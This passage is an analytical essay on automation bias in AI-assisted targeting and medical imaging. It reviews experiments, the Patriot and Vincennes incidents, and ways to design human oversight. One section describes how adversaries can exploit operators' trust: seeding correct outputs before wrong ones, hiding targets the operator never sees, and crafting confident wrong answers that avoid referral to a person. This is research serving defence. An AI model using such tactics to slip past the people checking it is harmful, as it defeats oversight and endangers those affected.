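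Laboratory tests seldom reproduce such conditions. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how a high cancer rate affects radiologists. The radiologists read sets of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, many times the share in ordinary screening. Most experiments with AI advice also use frequent targets and errors, because waiting for rare ones would take too long. An operator watching an empty road for hours could behave quite differently from the people in these experiments.

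### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. It can keep an approver from overruling the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most striking results on this bias.

Participants in the experiments played a drone operator, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot said whether it agreed, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or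 disagreed at random.

In the laboratory, 135 people changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their final answers were right in only 53.8% of the rounds in which it disagreed. In a second experiment, 423 people did the same task online with one of three virtual robots. They changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The 41.3% is lower than the paper's other numbers imply, since reversing two thirds of the answers at random would have left about 45% correct. A machine that showed its opinion in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

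Participants had little chance of telling from the robot's disagreements that it was a poor adviser. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have been expected to discount an adviser that disagreed with them half the time, but a good adviser can disagree that often too. If someone who is right 72% of the time works with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree in about a third of rounds. Over 12 rounds, this adviser would disagree six or more times in about one game out of six. Participants never learned which answers were right, and it made sense for them to follow the robot given that they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

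The task probably also exaggerates the effect, because participants could not check the robot's opinion against the picture. Once the symbol had gone, nothing in the picture showed whether the place held enemies, so they had only a faint memory to go on. An analyst who doubts a report can look at the truck again. The experiments therefore show how readily people defer when they cannot check, but they are weaker evidence about people who have a picture and time to examine it.

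### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, did have something to check. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which the survey described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer after receiving it.

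They switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted their answers about half the time, so they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than Holbrook's participants. Those who knew almost nothing about AI switched about 20% of the time when an AI advised them. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in the technology and that more familiarity corrects this.

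Switching measures reliance, though, and some switches corrected an error. The participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the first survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

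These percentages are more reassuring than they should be, because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even those figures seem to include people who had nothing to switch because their first answer already matched the wrong advice. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials behind that figure roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The 45% is poor evidence that people distrusted the machine, because it probably counts those who were right from the start and kept their answer.

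The difference between the groups is still encouraging. It remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which were 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public. West Point's training may have caused the difference, but the academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not. Kahn and colleagues count this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it is when errors are random. But a detector's test record does not show how it performs on inputs an enemy has chosen, so a well-trained officer could trust a deceived detector because it had tested well.

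### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Experts with years of practice can also defer to a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the method. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

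*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested only false alarms. Nine radiologists read brain scans with and without software that marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no software | Brain scans rated clear, false alarm |
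|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The losses on mammograms are huge, but they are measured against readings made with correct suggestions. Those suggestions may have helped, so wrong advice alone may have done less damage than the table shows. The false alarms had no measurable effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans. That result rests on 30 readings per group and could easily change with more readers, but it is plausible, because an expert can look at the marked spot and see an ordinary vessel, just as an analyst can check a false alarm about a truck.

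Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 test with X-ray images, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Right feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. On those figures, the software would help on average unless it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. That could justify a hospital buying it, but an army that bought a detector on the same reasoning could still miss every truck the enemy had disguised.

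People may even check a machine more critically than a colleague. In the double-reading study, the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was software. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the software had found. Final accuracy was lower with software as the first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software's threshold produced too many false alarms.

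The earlier example of dummy gun trucks assumed an operator who judged each picture without being swayed by the software. The software reported 80% of the dummies, the operator accepted 30% of those, and 24% of the dummies drew an attack. If the operator instead gives way in 58% of the cases where their own judgement contradicts the software, as Holbrook's participants did, the acceptance rate rises to 71% and 57% of the dummies draw an attack. If the operator gives way in only 10% of such cases, 30% of the dummies draw an attack. An army therefore benefits almost as much from operators who resist bad advice as from operators who are better at recognising dummies.

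### Friendly aircraft and an airliner

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. No enemy had deceived the system. Drawing partly on the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, Horowitz and Kahn attribute both shootdowns in part to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its identification friend-or-foe system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

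They describe a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed. On this account, the crews' credulity was only part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about AI advice in general. They argue that if commanders write standing procedures that direct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, and teaching operators about automation bias will not fix the problem.

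A Patriot crew, like a ship's officer, works from symbols on a screen, and it has very little time. A missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 60 km in a minute. A crew that believes such a missile is coming may risk its own life by waiting for a second opinion, so its approval is a much weaker safeguard than that of an analyst studying a parked vehicle. If an enemy could cause the same misidentification on purpose, the crew would have the same display and just as little time.

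People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. In both this case and the Tornado's, a person could have prevented the launch, and how much that safeguard helped depended on stress or routine. Training crews to doubt their computers might have saved the Tornado but could not have helped the airliner.

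### Attacks on the user's trust

An attacker who knows that a person will check the output can take that person into account. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on adversarial attacks has mostly ignored this possibility. They filtered 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 by keyword and by how similar their abstracts were to a set of topics, then checked the results by hand. Only nine dealt meaningfully with the people who use the attacked systems. A search based on titles and abstracts will miss some papers, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

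They also argue that attacks on a person and a machine together tend to limit themselves, because users who see a system make a few conspicuous errors stop relying on it, and fooling the system then achieves nothing. In their simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective, and the timing of an attack relative to the user's trust also mattered. Users stop checking a system that has been right for a long time. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust in the same way, by giving ten good suggestions before the first bad one.

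These results come from simulated users whose trust rose and fell by rules the researchers wrote. The study did not test whether real operators behave that way. One part of the argument may also fit war badly, because trust falls only when the user learns of the error. An operator who fires at a dummy may find out from the video, and after several such strikes may begin to doubt the software. But an operator never sees the truck that the software failed to report, so hiding trucks does not reduce the operator's trust, and the self-limiting loop would not stop an enemy from doing it every day.

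Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that match these cases. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Their experiment could measure only the first, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The Holbrook experiments have the same limit. So the best military-style evidence on automation bias concerns decoys and mistaken identity, and includes almost nothing on operators who become less watchful because the machine has raised no alarm.

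### When a person is likely to catch the trick

One reason to have people approve a machine's target reports is that people and machines still tend to fail on different pictures. A beginner could see the threat to KataGo's stones, and anyone can see a striped truck. People also know things that are not in the picture, such as where an air force keeps its fighters. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which operators caught automated errors and others in which they did not.

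Critics reply that armies buy these systems because people are too slow or make too many mistakes, and then expect the same people to correct the system. An approver with a queue of reports, a good detector and a waiting commander has a strong incentive to agree. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a detector could therefore make its rare failures more dangerous, and an enemy's tricks are meant to cause those failures.

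Sterz and colleagues list four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An operator who sees only the software's alerts can stop a strike on a dummy but does not know about a truck the software missed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. If an army holds the operator responsible for missed trucks, the operator's position is much like this.

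Operators need the raw imagery, and time to search it, to have a chance of catching the machine's misses. Checking for false alarms also takes time, but even in a fast war approvers may have more than seconds for each report. Ten analysts on duty round the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, longer than the radiologists spent on each CT scan. Approvers have less time when reports arrive in bursts or when the target may leave or shoot first.

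Extra time helps little if the picture itself is false, as it was for the radiologists with the forged scans. In that case a second sensor helps more, provided the trick does not affect it too. A thermal camera can expose a cold plywood tank, and sighting a lighthouse can expose a false position. The operator has to see the second sensor's data before approving, rather than a single score that combines all the data.

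The effect of training is harder to judge. The cadets' results suggest that it can help people resist bad advice in general, but warnings about specific forgeries had mixed effects, and two experienced breast specialists became worse at recognising genuine images after studying fakes. Holbrook's participants had no chance to learn how often their suspicions were wrong. Analysts should probably get that chance by practising on a mixture of deceptive and ordinary cases and learning the answers afterwards.

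How and when the screen shows the machine's answer may matter as well. RSNA (2023), the radiological society whose journal published the mammogram study, reported that the researchers wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that make readers think critically about it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. They may not be enough in a harder task, since Holbrook's participants had chosen an answer before the robot spoke and still abandoned it more often than not. Recording the first answer would at least let an army count how often its analysts abandoned a correct answer for the machine's.

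Software could also decide which cases need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, the system proceeds by itself, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. The method improved accuracy on some tasks, but the guarantee holds only when new pictures resemble those used to calibrate the system, and an enemy will try to make them differ. A good adversarial pattern produces a confident wrong answer, so the system would not refer the case to a person.

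None of the experiments described here tested military analysts supervising a detector that someone was deliberately deceiving. The experiment with cadets came closest, but they were students, and their adviser's errors occurred at random. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which suggests that public research on how analysts handle a deceived detector had hardly begun by May 2026. Armies may have run such tests in secret. A useful test would show the same disguised vehicles to two groups of analysts, one that sees only the detector's reports and one that can also search the full imagery. It would include few targets and long quiet periods, and would count misses as well as false approvals.
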